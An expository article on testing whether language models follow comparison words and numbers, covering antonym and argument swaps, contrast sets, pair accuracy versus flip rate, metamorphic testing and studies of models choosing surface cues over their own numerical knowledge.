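# Swapping Comparison Words and Numbers to Test Whether Language Models Track Order and Size

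## What happens when a comparison word is replaced by its opposite

A reversal test checks whether a language model follows the direction of a comparison. The tester asks a question, changes one element that should affect the answer, such as "longer" to "shorter", and checks whether the answer changes as logic requires. Accuracy on ordinary questions is not enough to show this, because a model can answer many of them correctly without comparing anything. For example, famous cities tend to be large, so a model that always names the more famous of two cities will often name the larger one.

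Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, give the example "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Rhine?" The Danube is about 2,850 kilometres long and the Rhine about 1,230, so the right answer is the Danube. If "longer" is replaced by "shorter", the lengths and the order of the names stay the same, but the right answer becomes the Rhine. To get both questions right by comparing, a model has to retrieve the two lengths, work out which is greater, and use the word "longer" or "shorter" to pick a river. A model that skips the last step can still get the first question right, perhaps because "Danube" and "long river" often occur together in its training text. It will give the same answer to the second question, which is wrong.

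### Three edits and their logic

The possible edits are easiest to see in a yes-or-no question such as "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?", where the answer is Yes. An antonym swap replaces the comparison word with its opposite, giving "Is the Danube shorter than the Rhine?" An argument swap keeps the word and exchanges the two items, giving "Is the Rhine longer than the Danube?" Both edits change the correct answer to No.

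If the Danube is longer than the Rhine, the Rhine cannot also be longer than the Danube, so the answers to the two questions cannot both be Yes. If the two lengths differ, one must be greater, so the answers cannot both be No. A comparison that excludes equality, as "longer than" does, is called strict. Papers on language models often use "antisymmetry" to mean that a comparison cannot hold in both directions. Mathematicians call this asymmetry, and keep "antisymmetry" for relations such as "at least as long as", which can hold in both directions only when the lengths are equal.

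"Shorter than" is the converse of "longer than", so "x is shorter than y" makes the same claim as "y is longer than x". The antonym swap and the argument swap therefore produce differently worded versions of the same question. Making both edits restores the original claim, so "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?" and "Is the Rhine shorter than the Danube?" both get Yes. These equivalences hold even when the two lengths are equal, because they depend only on what the words mean.

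*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) tests models by replacing the comparison word with its opposite and swapping the names. It describes a line of people in statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", rewrites some of these as "Bob is behind Amy", and checks whether the model's answer is correct and stays the same.

A number change alters a figure in the comparison. The answer to "Is the Rhine longer than 1,000 kilometres?" is Yes, but changing 1,000 to 1,500 makes it No. Changing 1,000 to 1,100 leaves it at Yes, because a number change flips the answer only if it moves the limit past the true value. For a true value v and two limits s < t, changing "more than s" to "more than t" turns Yes into No exactly when s < v ≤ t.

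Software testers call a rule of this kind a metamorphic relation. It specifies how the output should change when the input changes in a given way, and a tester can apply it without knowing the right answer. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 such rules from 44 papers. Under one of them, replacing a comparative word in a question with its antonym must change the answer. Under another, swapping "before" and "after" must change the answer, and under a third, rephrasing a comparative sentence must leave it the same.

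### When the answer need not flip

Replacing a comparison word with its opposite reverses the correct answer only when the two values are different and lie on one clear scale. If two rivers have exactly the same length, the correct answer to both "Is A longer than B?" and "Is A shorter than B?" is No, so a model that answers No to both is right. This happens because "shorter" is the opposite of "longer" but not its negation. The negation is "not longer", which also covers equal lengths.

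Near-ties cause similar trouble in practice, because sources disagree about small differences and a model may round them away. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) uses yes-or-no comparison questions in four forms and requires a minimum gap between the items, such as two years between release dates and five years between ages. It also uses a second model to note whether each No was based on the two values being equal.

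Swapping "at least" for "at most" leaves the answer unchanged when the count equals the number in the question. A hall with exactly 40 seats has at least 40 and also at most 40, so the answer is Yes both times, whereas "more than 40" and "fewer than 40" would both get No. To guarantee that the answer flips, a tester has to replace "at least 40" with "fewer than 40".

Replacing "before" with "after" can also leave the answer unchanged when two events overlap. Suppose a strike runs from Monday to Thursday and a festival from Wednesday to Saturday. If "before" means that one event ended before the other began, the strike came neither before nor after the festival, so the answer to both questions is No. Asking which event began first avoids this problem.

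Questions with vague words are harder to fix. One city can be "bigger" than another in area but smaller in population, so a model that switches between these senses from one question to the next can give answers that look contradictory but are both defensible. Plain adjectives such as "tall" and "short" leave a middle ground, since a man of average height is neither. Even "east of" becomes unclear for places on opposite sides of the 180-degree meridian, and Arcuschin and colleagues avoided longitudes near that line.

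Some questions have the same answer after the comparison word is replaced by its opposite. For the Danube and the Rhine, the answer to "Does the longer of the two rivers flow through Germany?" is Yes, and it is still Yes if "longer" becomes "shorter". Automatic editing easily produces such cases. Cho and colleagues checked by hand 967 cases in which GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B or Hermes 2 had apparently broken a metamorphic relation, and judged 62% of them to be real faults. Faulty edits were the most common source of false alarms, and some of those edits had changed too little to alter the answer.

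### Superlatives

When a prompt compares only two items, a superlative works like a comparative. One prompt from Lehmann and colleagues asks which of two universities has "the largest student body". Changing "largest" to "smallest" there has the same effect as changing "larger" to "smaller".

With more than two items, swapping "longest" for "shortest" moves the right answer from one end of the ordered list to the other. If n rivers are ordered by length, x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ, the longest is xₙ and the shortest is x₁. The n − 2 rivers between them don't affect either answer, so a model could put them in any of (n − 2)! orders and still pass. That is 6 orders for five rivers and 40,320 for ten. Testing the order of the middle rivers requires a different question, such as which river is second longest, or a direct comparison of two of them.

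The people at the ends of the line can also be easier to place than the rest. Jiang and Zhai always ask about these two people, and they point out that each appears in only one statement, which by itself shows which end that person is at. A model can therefore answer without working out the whole order.

A change of answer alone is also weaker evidence when the list is longer. If a model correctly names the longer of two rivers and then switches to the other when asked for the "shorter", the new answer must be right. With five rivers, the model can switch to any of four others, and only one of them is the shortest.

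### Accuracy, pair accuracy and flip rate

Accuracy is the share of single questions that a model answers correctly. Pair accuracy is the share of original and edited pairs in which it answers both questions correctly. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) applies the same all-or-nothing rule to larger groups of edited test items and calls the measure contrast consistency. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the answer changes, whether or not it is right.

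*COM2SENSE* (2021), a collection of about 4,000 pairs of true-or-false sentences on everyday matters, illustrates accuracy and pair accuracy with three pairs. A model that judges three of the six sentences correctly has an accuracy of 50%. If it gets both sentences right in only one of the three pairs, its pair accuracy is 33%. The best pretrained models of the time reached about 71% accuracy and 51% pair accuracy. That is roughly the pair accuracy expected if success on one sentence had no bearing on the other, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.50.

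Models with the same accuracy can differ widely on the other two measures. Here are three imaginary ones, each answering "longer" and "shorter" questions about many pairs of rivers:

| Model | Accuracy | Pair accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the right lengths but ignores the comparison word | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Flips a coin for every answer | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Follows the comparison word but has half the pairs of lengths the wrong way round | 50% | 50% | 100% |

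A model that always picks the longer river gets every "longer" question right and every "shorter" question wrong, so it never gets both questions in a pair right. A model that guesses at random gets both right a quarter of the time, because ½ × ½ = ¼. Pair accuracy below 25% on two-answer questions therefore suggests that a model is doing something more systematic than guessing.

High accuracy on both versions narrows the possible range of pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gets both questions right, but doesn't determine its exact value. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 original questions and 90 of the 100 edited ones. It gets both questions right in 90 pairs if its errors on the two versions fall in the same ten pairs, but in only 80 if no pair contains two errors. Jiang and Zhai show that, for accuracies a and b on the two versions, pair accuracy can take any value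 from max(0, a + b − 1) to min(a, b).

In their own results with 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 averaged 73.1% accuracy over the two wordings. Its pair accuracy could therefore have been anywhere from about 46% to 73%, and it was 56.8%. The gap was larger in *Lost with a Map* (2026), which tests whether models pick the currently valid value in a conversation. Qwen-7B-IT had an accuracy of 43.4% and a pair accuracy of 2.7%.

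The flip rate has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't measure whether the answers are correct. A model that wrongly ranks the Rhine as longer than the Danube will name the Rhine as the longer river and the Danube as the shorter. Its answer flips as it should but is wrong both times. *Aligning with Logic* (2024) uses a measure of this kind called "negation invariance", the share of item pairs for which a model reverses its judgement when the tester inverts the relation. A model could score a perfect 1 while being wrong about every pair.

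Cho and colleagues found such coherent errors in about 27% of their tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, where the metamorphic relation held although the model's original answer was wrong. Most of their relations require the answer to stay the same, but the share was still 23% for antonym swaps, which were not limited to comparison words.

Accuracy and flip rate together determine pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which both answers are right, which neither measure determines alone. On two-answer questions where the right answer must flip, a model that gives the same answer to both versions gets exactly one right, so pair accuracy = accuracy − (1 − flip rate)/2. A model with 90% accuracy and a flip rate of 84% has a pair accuracy of 82%.

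### Four faults that can spoil a pair

A low pair accuracy does not identify its own cause. A model may ignore the comparison word, ignore the order of the items, favour one answer word, or lack the facts. In its pure form, each fault leaves a different trace on the questions about the Danube and the Rhine:

| Fault | Is the Danube longer than the Rhine? | Is the Danube shorter than the Rhine? | Is the Rhine longer than the Danube? |
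|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No | No |
| Comparison word ignored | Yes | Yes (wrong) | No |
| Item order ignored | Yes | No | Yes (wrong) |
| Answer bias towards Yes | Yes | Yes (wrong) | Yes (wrong) |
| Missing facts (lengths reversed) | No (wrong) | Yes (wrong) | Yes (wrong) |

An antonym swap alone cannot distinguish a model that ignores "shorter" from one that favours Yes, since both answer Yes twice. The argument swap distinguishes them. Real models don't fit the table's patterns as neatly. For instance, a model may follow the comparison word most of the time but make more errors on low-end words such as "shorter".

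A model that ignores item order loses track of which item the comparison is about. *oLMpics* (2019) had models fill a gap with "larger" or "smaller" in sentences that compare the sizes of two objects. RoBERTa-L, an early language model, did this well overall, but when one of the objects was the sun, it mostly chose "larger" regardless of the rest of the sentence.

Models can make the opposite mistake on questions of the form "Which is longer, A or B?", where the order of the names should not matter. A model that lets the order influence its choice has a position bias. If it always picks the river named first, it answers "the Danube" to both "longer" and "shorter". A model that ignores the comparison word might do the same, so distinguishing the two requires also listing the Rhine first. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) compares choices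 before and after swapping the order, and attributes the low consistency of all its models to position bias. Among the ten open models that Lehmann and colleagues tested, order of mention was the strongest of the surface cues. Qwen3-1.7B, one of the smallest, was about twice as likely to answer correctly when the larger item was in the position it favoured.

Answer bias can depend on which comparison words a question uses. In tests by Jiang and Zhai, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 93.1% of the original questions, which used "in front of" and "behind". When they reworded the same line-ups with "left" and "right", its accuracy fell to 70.9%, and it answered Yes to 78% of the questions, although Yes was correct for only half.

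Missing facts are the one fault that has nothing to do with comparison, and testers can isolate it in two ways. They can supply every fact in the prompt, as Jiang and Zhai do, so that the model needs no outside knowledge. Or they can ask for the facts separately. Lehmann and colleagues asked each model for both the two numbers and the comparison, then checked whether its choice agreed with its own numbers. In all ten models, which ranged from about 1 to 32 billion parameters (the values adjusted during training), ranking the items by those numbers gave the right answer more often than the model's direct choice did. Many of the wrong choices therefore came from models that had good enough numbers but did not use them.

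## Reading comprehension questions with "shortest" changed to "longest"

Reading comprehension tests put the facts in a passage, so a model seldom gets a comparison question wrong for lack of knowledge. The reversal test in its current form grew out of such tests in 2020, when Gardner and colleagues edited items from ten existing datasets by hand, making small changes that usually altered the correct answer. They called an item and its edited versions a contrast set. Linguists had long compared "minimal pairs", such as two words that differ in one sound, and earlier researchers had tested language models in a similar way. Gardner and colleagues added the grouping into sets and a score for getting a whole set right.

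The edited questions are meant to get around patterns that question writers leave in a dataset. DROP, for example, contains questions about Wikipedia passages on American football games, census results and wars. The most common answer to its "How many...?" questions is 2, and questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the passage. The training and test questions share these patterns, so a model can score well on the test without counting or sorting anything.

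### Editing DROP and MATRES by hand

Some of the DROP edits reversed the meaning of part of a question, for example by changing "shortest" to "longest" or "later" to "earlier". Others changed the order of events by exchanging the two events in the question, moving them around in the passage, or swapping their dates. The remaining edits added reasoning steps. In the original data, football questions often required several steps already, as in a question about the difference in yards between a team's first touchdown and its last, but questions about the other kinds of passage did not.

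Swapping the dates of two events is a particularly clean test because it reverses which event came first without changing the question or the order in which the events are mentioned. A model that always picks the event mentioned first will give the same answer both times. Exchanging the two events in a "Which happened first?" question changes the wording but not the right answer.

The model was MTMSN, which adds DROP-specific components to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It scored 79.9 F1 on the original test and 54.2 on the edited questions. F1 measures the overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of the correct one, and a perfect match scores 100. The model's contrast consistency, the share of sets in which it scored above 80 F1 on every item, was 39.0%.

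The fall of 25.7 points mixes all these edits, so it does not show how well MTMSN follows words like "longest". A breakdown of 100 edited questions gives a better idea:

| Edit to the DROP question or passage | Number of questions | MTMSN's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reasoning steps | 38 | 67.5 |
| Reversed meaning | 37 | 53.2 |
| Changed order of events | 25 | 47.3 |

Reversals and changes of order were harder for MTMSN than extra steps, although the samples are small. Even the "reversed meaning" group mixes changes to comparison words with other edits, such as turning "How many countries...?" into "Which countries...?"

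In MATRES, a dataset built on about 300 news articles, the task is to decide whether one event happened before or after another. In one sentence, Colonel Collins "followed a normal progression once she was picked" as an astronaut, so the picking came first. Changing "once" to "before" puts the picking second. The editors also changed verb tenses, or moved the clauses around without changing which event came first in time.

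CogCompTime 2.0, a system for ordering events, got 73.2% of the original MATRES items right and 63.3% of the edited ones, with a consistency of 40.6%. Its accuracy was 66.5% when the edit changed the order in which the events appeared, 61.8% when it changed the tense and 60.0% when it changed a conjunction such as "once" or "before". Conjunctions may not be the hardest kind of edit, because the 6.5-point gap could easily be chance with only about 96 conjunction edits and about 196 changes in order of appearance.

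Scores may also have fallen because the edited items are harder or less clear. Gardner and colleagues checked this by answering questions themselves for four of the ten datasets, and their scores fell by only 0.4 to 6.8 points. Neither DROP nor MATRES was among the four, so harder or less clear items may explain some of the fall on those two.

*Break, Perturb, Build* (Geva, Wolfson and Berant, 2021) tested two later models on the same hand-edited DROP questions. TASE, a version of RoBERTa with separate output layers for counting and arithmetic, scored 60.4 F1, against 83.5 on ordinary DROP questions. UnifiedQA, a general question-answering model, scored 30 after training on DROP, against 33.9 on ordinary questions. Because its ordinary score was already so low, the small difference is not evidence of robustness. Both models are far behind current ones, so their scores are weak evidence of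 how a 2026 model would do.

### How low is a low consistency?

A low consistency can come from low accuracy alone. Among the ten datasets, consistency was lowest on MC-TACO, which tests common sense about how long events last, how often they happen and in what order. RoBERTa got both the original and the edited item right in only 8.0% of its pairs. It answered 38% of the originals and 14% of the edited items correctly, or 26% overall. If those correct answers had been spread randomly across all the items, it would have got both right in about 6.8% of pairs (0.26 × 0.26 ≈ 0.068).

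*How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) makes this kind of comparison for several contrast sets. It finds that RoBERTa's consistency of 8.0% on MC-TACO is higher than that of an equally accurate model in 95.2% of cases. The analysis covers only sets with exactly two members, so it excludes DROP and MATRES, where many items have several edits.

Gardner and colleagues point out that a contrast set can reveal a model's faults, but high consistency on it doesn't prove there are none, because nobody can write every possible edit of an item. A model might handle "shortest" and "longest" correctly in every test question and still fail on "least long".

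### "Before" and "after" in TORQUE

*TORQUE* (Ning, Wu and colleagues, 2020) included contrast questions in its dataset from the start. Paid crowd workers marked the events in two-sentence news passages, asked a question about their order, and then changed the time relation to make a new question. They had to keep the same event in the question and make sure the answer changed. About half of the 21,200 questions they wrote are edits of this kind.

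The paper explains the purpose with the sentence "He ate his breakfast and went out." If the question is what happened after he ate, the answer is "went". There are only two events and the question mentions one, so a model can choose the other without understanding "after". The contrast question asks what happened before he ate. The passage doesn't say, so a model that picks the remaining event gets it wrong.

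TORQUE is a stricter test than a choice between two items because its answers are lists of events. Some events may overlap with the one in the question, so the right answer to "after" isn't necessarily every event left out of the answer to "before", and a model has to place each event in time separately.

RoBERTa-large, the best model tested, gave exactly the right list for 51.1% of the test questions. A human, one of the paper's authors, scored 84.5% on a sample of 100. The gap was larger for whole groups of contrast questions, where RoBERTa-large got 34.5% of the groups right and the human 82.5%. For groups, a list counted as right if it reached 80 F1, a slightly lower standard than for single questions. The human's scores make it hard to blame RoBERTa-large's inconsistency on unclear questions, which were a possible explanation for the results on DROP and MATRES.

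RoBERTa-large had also trained on thousands of contrast questions, unlike the models Gardner and colleagues tested. Halving the training data lowered its score only slightly, which suggests that more questions of the same kind would not have helped much.

More capable models also make this mistake. *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?* (2023) swapped "before" and "after" in yes-or-no questions, and GPT-4 gave the same answer to both versions about 27% of the time, even with worked examples in the prompt.

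### Two people and one comparison

News passages and football reports involve many skills besides comparison. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) generates much simpler tests from templates. A typical passage compares two people in one sentence, and the question uses a different comparison word. The paper tests BERT-large trained on SQuAD, a popular reading comprehension dataset, where the model scored 93.2 F1.

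| Passage | Question | BERT-large's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Victoria is younger than Dylan. | Who is less young? | 20.0% |
| Jacob is shorter than Kimberly. | Who is taller? | 67.3% |
| Logan became a farmer before Danielle did. | Who became a farmer last? | 82.9% |
| Anna is worried about the project, and Matthew is extremely worried. | Who is least worried? | 91.3% |
| Jeremy is more optimistic than Taylor. | Who is more pessimistic? | 100.0% |

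Guessing between the two names would fail about half the time, so failure rates of 80% or more point to a systematic error. BERT-large answered "Jeremy" to the last question, perhaps because "more" appears in both the passage and the question. But position bias could also explain the error, because Jeremy is named first, as are Jacob and Logan, whom the model wrongly chose in the second and third examples.

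*Beyond Accuracy* also tests whether models can recognise duplicate questions. "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and the same question with "before" are not duplicates, but BERT-base got 98.0% of such pairs wrong, compared with 34.4% for RoBERTa-base. However, RoBERTa-base failed on every pair like "How can I become more optimistic?" and "How can I become less pessimistic?", which do mean the same thing. It may have treated a changed comparison word as a sign of a different question, regardless of meaning. A test that only includes edits that change the answer would not reveal this.

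### Superlatives and the set they compare

To understand a superlative, the reader has to work out which things the writer is comparing, a step that "longer" and "shorter" don't need. Pyatkin, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Superlatives in Context*, call these things the comparison set. If one sentence says that Tom went fishing with friends and the next says that he "caught the largest fish", the reader needs the first sentence to work out that the set is the fish the group caught that day.

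To see how common this is, Pyatkin and colleagues labelled 3,146 superlatives from Wikipedia, news, product reviews, dialogues and novels. About 42% left some part of the comparison unstated or relied on another sentence for it. In about a third, an event limited the set of things being compared, as catching does in the fishing example. GPT-4 had difficulty using the context to fill in the missing parts.

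Their labelling scheme separates the parts of a superlative, including the comparison set, the property (such as size), and the direction. Changing "largest" to "smallest" alters only the direction, but it can expose a mistake about the set. Suppose a report says that the Broncos kicked field goals of 31 and 48 yards and their opponents kicked one of 20. A model that overlooks the word "Broncos" will correctly answer 48 yards when asked for "the Broncos' longest field goal". Asked for the shortest, it will answer 20 instead of 31, because it looks for the shortest field goal by either team.

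An error after a superlative swap is therefore harder to interpret than an error after swapping "longer" and "shorter" in a question that names both items. In the football example, asking the model to list the Broncos' field goals would reveal the cause.

### Training on swapped questions

If models fail on reversed questions because they have rarely seen them, adding some to the training data should help. *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering* (Asai and Hajishirzi, 2020) did this for RoBERTa on three datasets. WIQA asks how a change affects a process, with the answers "more", "less" and "no effect". QuaRel has questions such as whether the sun would appear larger from Mercury or from Earth. The paper tested only the HotpotQA questions that compare two entities described in the passages.

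Annotators went through common verbs and adjectives and wrote 64 pairs of opposites, such as "later" and "earlier" or "increase" and "decrease". A program reversed training questions by swapping these words or, in some cases, by adding or removing "not", and then changed the answers to match. If a question had two candidate answers, the program switched to the other one. WIQA questions contain both a cause and an effect. Reversing one of them changes "more" to "less", reversing both leaves the answer unchanged, and "no effect" always stays the same.

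Asai and Hajishirzi also added a penalty for inconsistency to the training objective. If a is the right answer to question q, and a′ is the right answer to the reversed question q′, the penalty for the pair is

|log p(a | q) − log p(a′ | q′)|,

where p is the probability that the model gives to the answer. A model that gives the right answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 gets a penalty of log 3, or about 1.1. One that gives both 0.3 gets no penalty at all, although it is probably wrong twice. The penalty only pushes the two probabilities together, and the ordinary training loss has to push them up. For this reason the penalty starts only after several rounds of ordinary training. A similar term covers chains of causes in WIQA.

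The table shows the results, with "violations" meaning the percentage of cases in which the answers to related questions contradict each other:

| Measure | RoBERTa alone | With added questions | With added questions and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIQA accuracy | 77.5% | 78.3% | 78.5% |
| WIQA violations | 12.0% | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| QuaRel accuracy | 80.0% | 84.7% | 85.0% |
| QuaRel violations | 19.2% | 13.3% | 10.3% |
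| HotpotQA F1 | 75.5 | 78.0 | 76.9 |
| HotpotQA violations | 65.2% | 6.3% | 7.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the added questions. The penalty helped a little on WIQA and QuaRel but made both results slightly worse on HotpotQA. HotpotQA had by far the most violations to begin with. RoBERTa scored 75.5 F1 there but still contradicted itself on almost two thirds of the reversed questions. For example, it named the same film director as having both "more scope of profession" and "less scope of profession" than another. The original HotpotQA training data contained no pairs of opposite questions that would have discouraged this.

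Opposites account for only part of the gains. On HotpotQA, questions with an added "not" contributed as much as those with antonyms. On WIQA, the combined method cut violations from 13.9% to 8.3% for reversed questions, a smaller improvement than the drop from 10.0% to 2.5% for chains of causes. Asai and Hajishirzi also tried adding ordinary paraphrases to check whether any extra data would work as well. The paraphrases did not reduce violations on WIQA, but on QuaRel they cut violations to 14.5%, close to the result for logically reversed questions. Much of the benefit on QuaRel may therefore have come just from adding examples to a very small dataset.

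It is also unclear how far such training carries over to other wording, because the same program used the same rules to produce both the reversed training questions and the questions for measuring violations. After Geva and colleagues trained TASE on DROP questions edited by their own program, its consistency on new questions from that program rose from 35.7% to 48.9%. On questions that Gardner and colleagues had edited by hand, however, its F1 rose only from 60.4 to 61.1, and UnifiedQA's fell from 30 to 29.6. Comparison swaps were only one of several kinds of edit in this training, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from them in particular. Still, it suggests that a model can learn to handle one program's edits without getting much better at similar edits by people.

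### Swaps made by a program

Writing contrast sets by hand is slow. The DROP set took three people about 16 hours, and the MATRES set took two people about 25 hours. Geva and colleagues instead had a program break each question into steps, change one step, and write a new question from the result. For a comparison, the program swaps "highest" and "lowest" in the final step. For example, "Which singer is younger, Shirley Manson or Jim Kerr?" becomes a question about which of them is older, and the answer changes to the other singer.

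Crowd workers approved 90.2% of a sample of these swaps for DROP and 88.5% for HotpotQA. TASE and UnifiedQA scored 10 to 30 F1 points lower on the swapped questions than on the originals. About one swap in ten was faulty, which could explain a 10-point drop but not a 30-point one.

A program that only looks for superlatives and replaces them would make many more mistakes. Pyatkin and colleagues first collected 4,465 words that a grammar tool had tagged as possible superlatives. Of these, 1,319 (about 30%) were not superlatives. Examples include "least" in "at least" and "most" in "most people".

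Geva and colleagues' program has to work out the new answer, whereas a test based on a metamorphic relation only compares the model's two answers. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with language models and finds that publications increased sharply after 2024.

The catalogue of 191 relations by Cho and colleagues includes several for comparisons. Besides the relations for antonyms and for "before" and "after", one for sentiment analysis requires the result to change when the two compared objects are swapped. These relations only require a different answer, so they measure the flip rate rather than pair accuracy.

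Cho and colleagues tested 36 of the 191 relations, but not the comparison rules. They chose relations that suited several tasks or were easy to implement, and applied them to 1,000 items from each of four datasets, covering question answering, logical inference, sentiment and relations between entities. They ran about 561,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. On average, the models broke a relation in 18% of tests (14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama and 21% for Hermes 2). The rate varied by relation, from almost 0% for some to 80% for one.

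The rule closest to an antonym swap of a comparison word replaces words in general with their opposites, and the models broke it in 27% of tests. The 80% figure is for a rule that resembles an argument swap. This rule exchanges two entities in a one-way relation, such as parent and child, and the answer should then be the opposite relation. Cho and colleagues list it among the most effective rules, with few false alarms, but they checked only three of its failures per model, or nine in all. They also warn that two entities can have several correct relations, such as "son" and "successor", and that their automatic comparison of answers may count some correct ones as failures.

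False alarms matter for any of these rates, and they made up about 38% of the failures that Cho and colleagues checked by hand. The paper's introduction gives an ambiguously labeled "true positive (FP) rate" of around 60%, but the results section makes clear that this refers to real faults. Earlier studies of metamorphic testing for language tasks reported false-alarm rates from 0% to 57%.

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so some tests also fail by chance. When Cho and colleagues repeated every failed test nine more times, only 28% failed in all ten runs, although 62% failed in more than half. A single failed swap is weak evidence about a model unless the tester repeats it.

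## Asking which of two things is larger, then which is smaller

Comparison questions without a passage, such as those about the Danube and the Rhine, also test what a model knows. Lehmann and colleagues gave each of ten open models nearly 150,000 such prompts, half asking for the larger item and half for the smaller. They also asked each model separately for the figures being compared.

### Twelve prompts for each pair

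The items and their true values come from Wikidata, a public database of facts linked to Wikipedia. For each of ten attributes, Lehmann and colleagues took up to 1,000 of the most popular items by page views. They sorted the items by value, split them into a lower and an upper half, and paired each item with one random item from each half. The pairs therefore include both close values and very different ones.

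| Attribute | Items | Pairs in which the more popular item is larger |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic number of elements | 118 | 24% |
| Height of buildings | 1,000 | 50% |
| Population of cities | 1,000 | 63% |
| Population of countries | 196 | 68% |
| Elevation of mountains | 997 | 56% |
| Social media followers of people | 999 | 58% |
| Heat of chilli peppers | 45 | 61% |
| Length of rivers | 999 | 61% |
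| Capacity of stadiums | 999 | 65% |
| Student numbers of universities | 1,000 | 61% |

Popular items are usually larger, but chemical elements are an exception, since familiar elements such as carbon and oxygen have low atomic numbers.

Three prompts ask for the item with the higher value and three for the item with the lower value. Each prompt appears with the names in both orders, which makes twelve prompts per pair. One begins "Only state the name of the longer river. Which river is longer?" and then gives the two names. The opposite version changes "longer" to "shorter" in both places, so the comparison word is hard to overlook.

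The models were Llama 3 (1 and 8 billion parameters), OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 32 billion), Qwen3 (1.7, 8 and 32 billion) and Mistral (7 and 24 billion), all small by the standards of late 2026. In the main tests they answered without writing out any reasoning first.

### Comparing a model's choices with its own numbers

To get a model's estimates, Lehmann and colleagues asked for each figure in three wordings and kept the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. Suppose a model estimates the Danube's length at 2,500 kilometres and the Rhine's at 1,400. Both figures are wrong, but they put the rivers in the right order. If the model then answers that the Rhine is longer, missing facts don't explain the error.

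The paper calculates three scores from these answers. Pairwise accuracy is the share of direct choices that are right, and numerical accuracy is the share of pairs for which the model's numbers are in the right order. Internal consistency is the share of direct choices that agree with those numbers.

Every model was more accurate when giving numbers than when choosing directly between two things, and the smallest models' direct choices were barely better than chance. Accuracy on direct choices rose with model size. Numerical accuracy did not always rise, and Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models. The larger models' advantage on direct choices therefore can't come only from knowing more.

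Two details of the scoring favour the numbers. When an answer contained several figures, the program kept the one closest to the truth, because models often mentioned a year as well as a population. Lehmann and colleagues also left out questions without a usable answer, which removed 11.4% of Llama3-8B's questions on average and 47.6% for one attribute. If the missing figures were mostly for obscure items, the remaining questions were easier, which may have helped Llama3-8B beat larger models. This would not explain why Llama3-8B's numbers did better than its choices, because both scores cover the same questions.

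These scores also rely on one selected estimate of each length, but the three wordings often produced different estimates, especially in smaller models. A choice that contradicts the selected estimate might therefore agree with another one.

### Lower accuracy when the question asks for the smaller item

Linguists use "polarity" for whether a comparison word points to the high end of a scale, like "longer", or the low end, like "shorter". Lehmann and colleagues measured its effect by subtracting each model's accuracy on the three low-end prompts from its accuracy on the three high-end ones. Models were usually less accurate when asked for the smaller item. The gap shrank with model size and was negligible for Qwen3-32B. The paper plots each model's gap as a bar but doesn't give the values.

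A model whose answers didn't depend on the comparison word would choose the same item both times, so its two accuracies would add up to 100%, as with 70% and 30%. Suppose another model is right on 80% of "longer" questions and 70% of "shorter" ones. It chooses the longer river 80% of the time when asked for the longer one and 30% when asked for the shorter, so the comparison word has a large effect. But averaged over both versions, it chooses the longer river 55% of the time, while a model that was always right would choose it 50% of the time.

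This holds for any two accuracies. If a is the accuracy on high-end questions and b the accuracy on low-end ones, the overall share of choices that go to the larger item is

½ + (a − b)/2.

A polarity gap of 10 points therefore means that the model chooses the larger item 5 points too often. The gap cannot show whether this comes from difficulty with the word "shorter" or from some feature of longer rivers that makes the model more likely to choose them.

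A fixed preference for the first or second name can't produce the gap by itself, because every pair appears in both orders. A model that always picks the first name scores 50% on both versions and has no gap. So a small gap is a good sign only if accuracy is also high.

### Separating order, popularity and word association

Lehmann and colleagues looked for three surface cues that might influence a choice: the order of the names, the popularity of the items, and the association between an item's name and words such as "longest". These cues are hard to separate in ordinary data. Mount Everest is high, famous, and often mentioned near the word "highest", so a correct answer about it could come from its height, its fame, or that association.

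To measure association, they used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. They scored each name by whether it was closer to five high-end words, such as "tallest" and "big", or to five low-end words, such as "shortest" and "tiny". The scores are often misleading. For example, the Red Fort in Delhi (33 metres) scores as taller than the Colonius tower in Cologne (266 metres).

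They then built a balanced subset of the questions, using four yes-or-no properties:

- whether the larger item is the more popular one
- whether the larger item comes first
- whether the larger item has the stronger association with high-end words
- whether the model's own numbers are in the right order

These properties have 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Taking the same number of questions from each combination ensures that, for example, the more popular items are no more likely than the others to be larger or to come first. This means discarding many questions. For OLMo2-32B, 7,200 of 22,834 questions about cities remained, but only 96 of 4,704 about countries, which is one question per combination for each of the six prompts. On their own, the balanced results for countries are therefore very weak evidence.

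A risk ratio measures the effect of each property. It is the model's accuracy when the property is present divided by its accuracy when the property is absent. Suppose a model gets 66 out of 100 questions right when the larger item is the more popular one, and 55 out of 100 when it is the less popular one. The risk ratio for popularity is then 0.66/0.55 = 1.2. A ratio of 1 would mean popularity made no difference. Ratios from models with different accuracies are not directly comparable, because an 11-point improvement gives a ratio of 1.2 when it starts from 55% but only about 1.14 when it starts from 80%.

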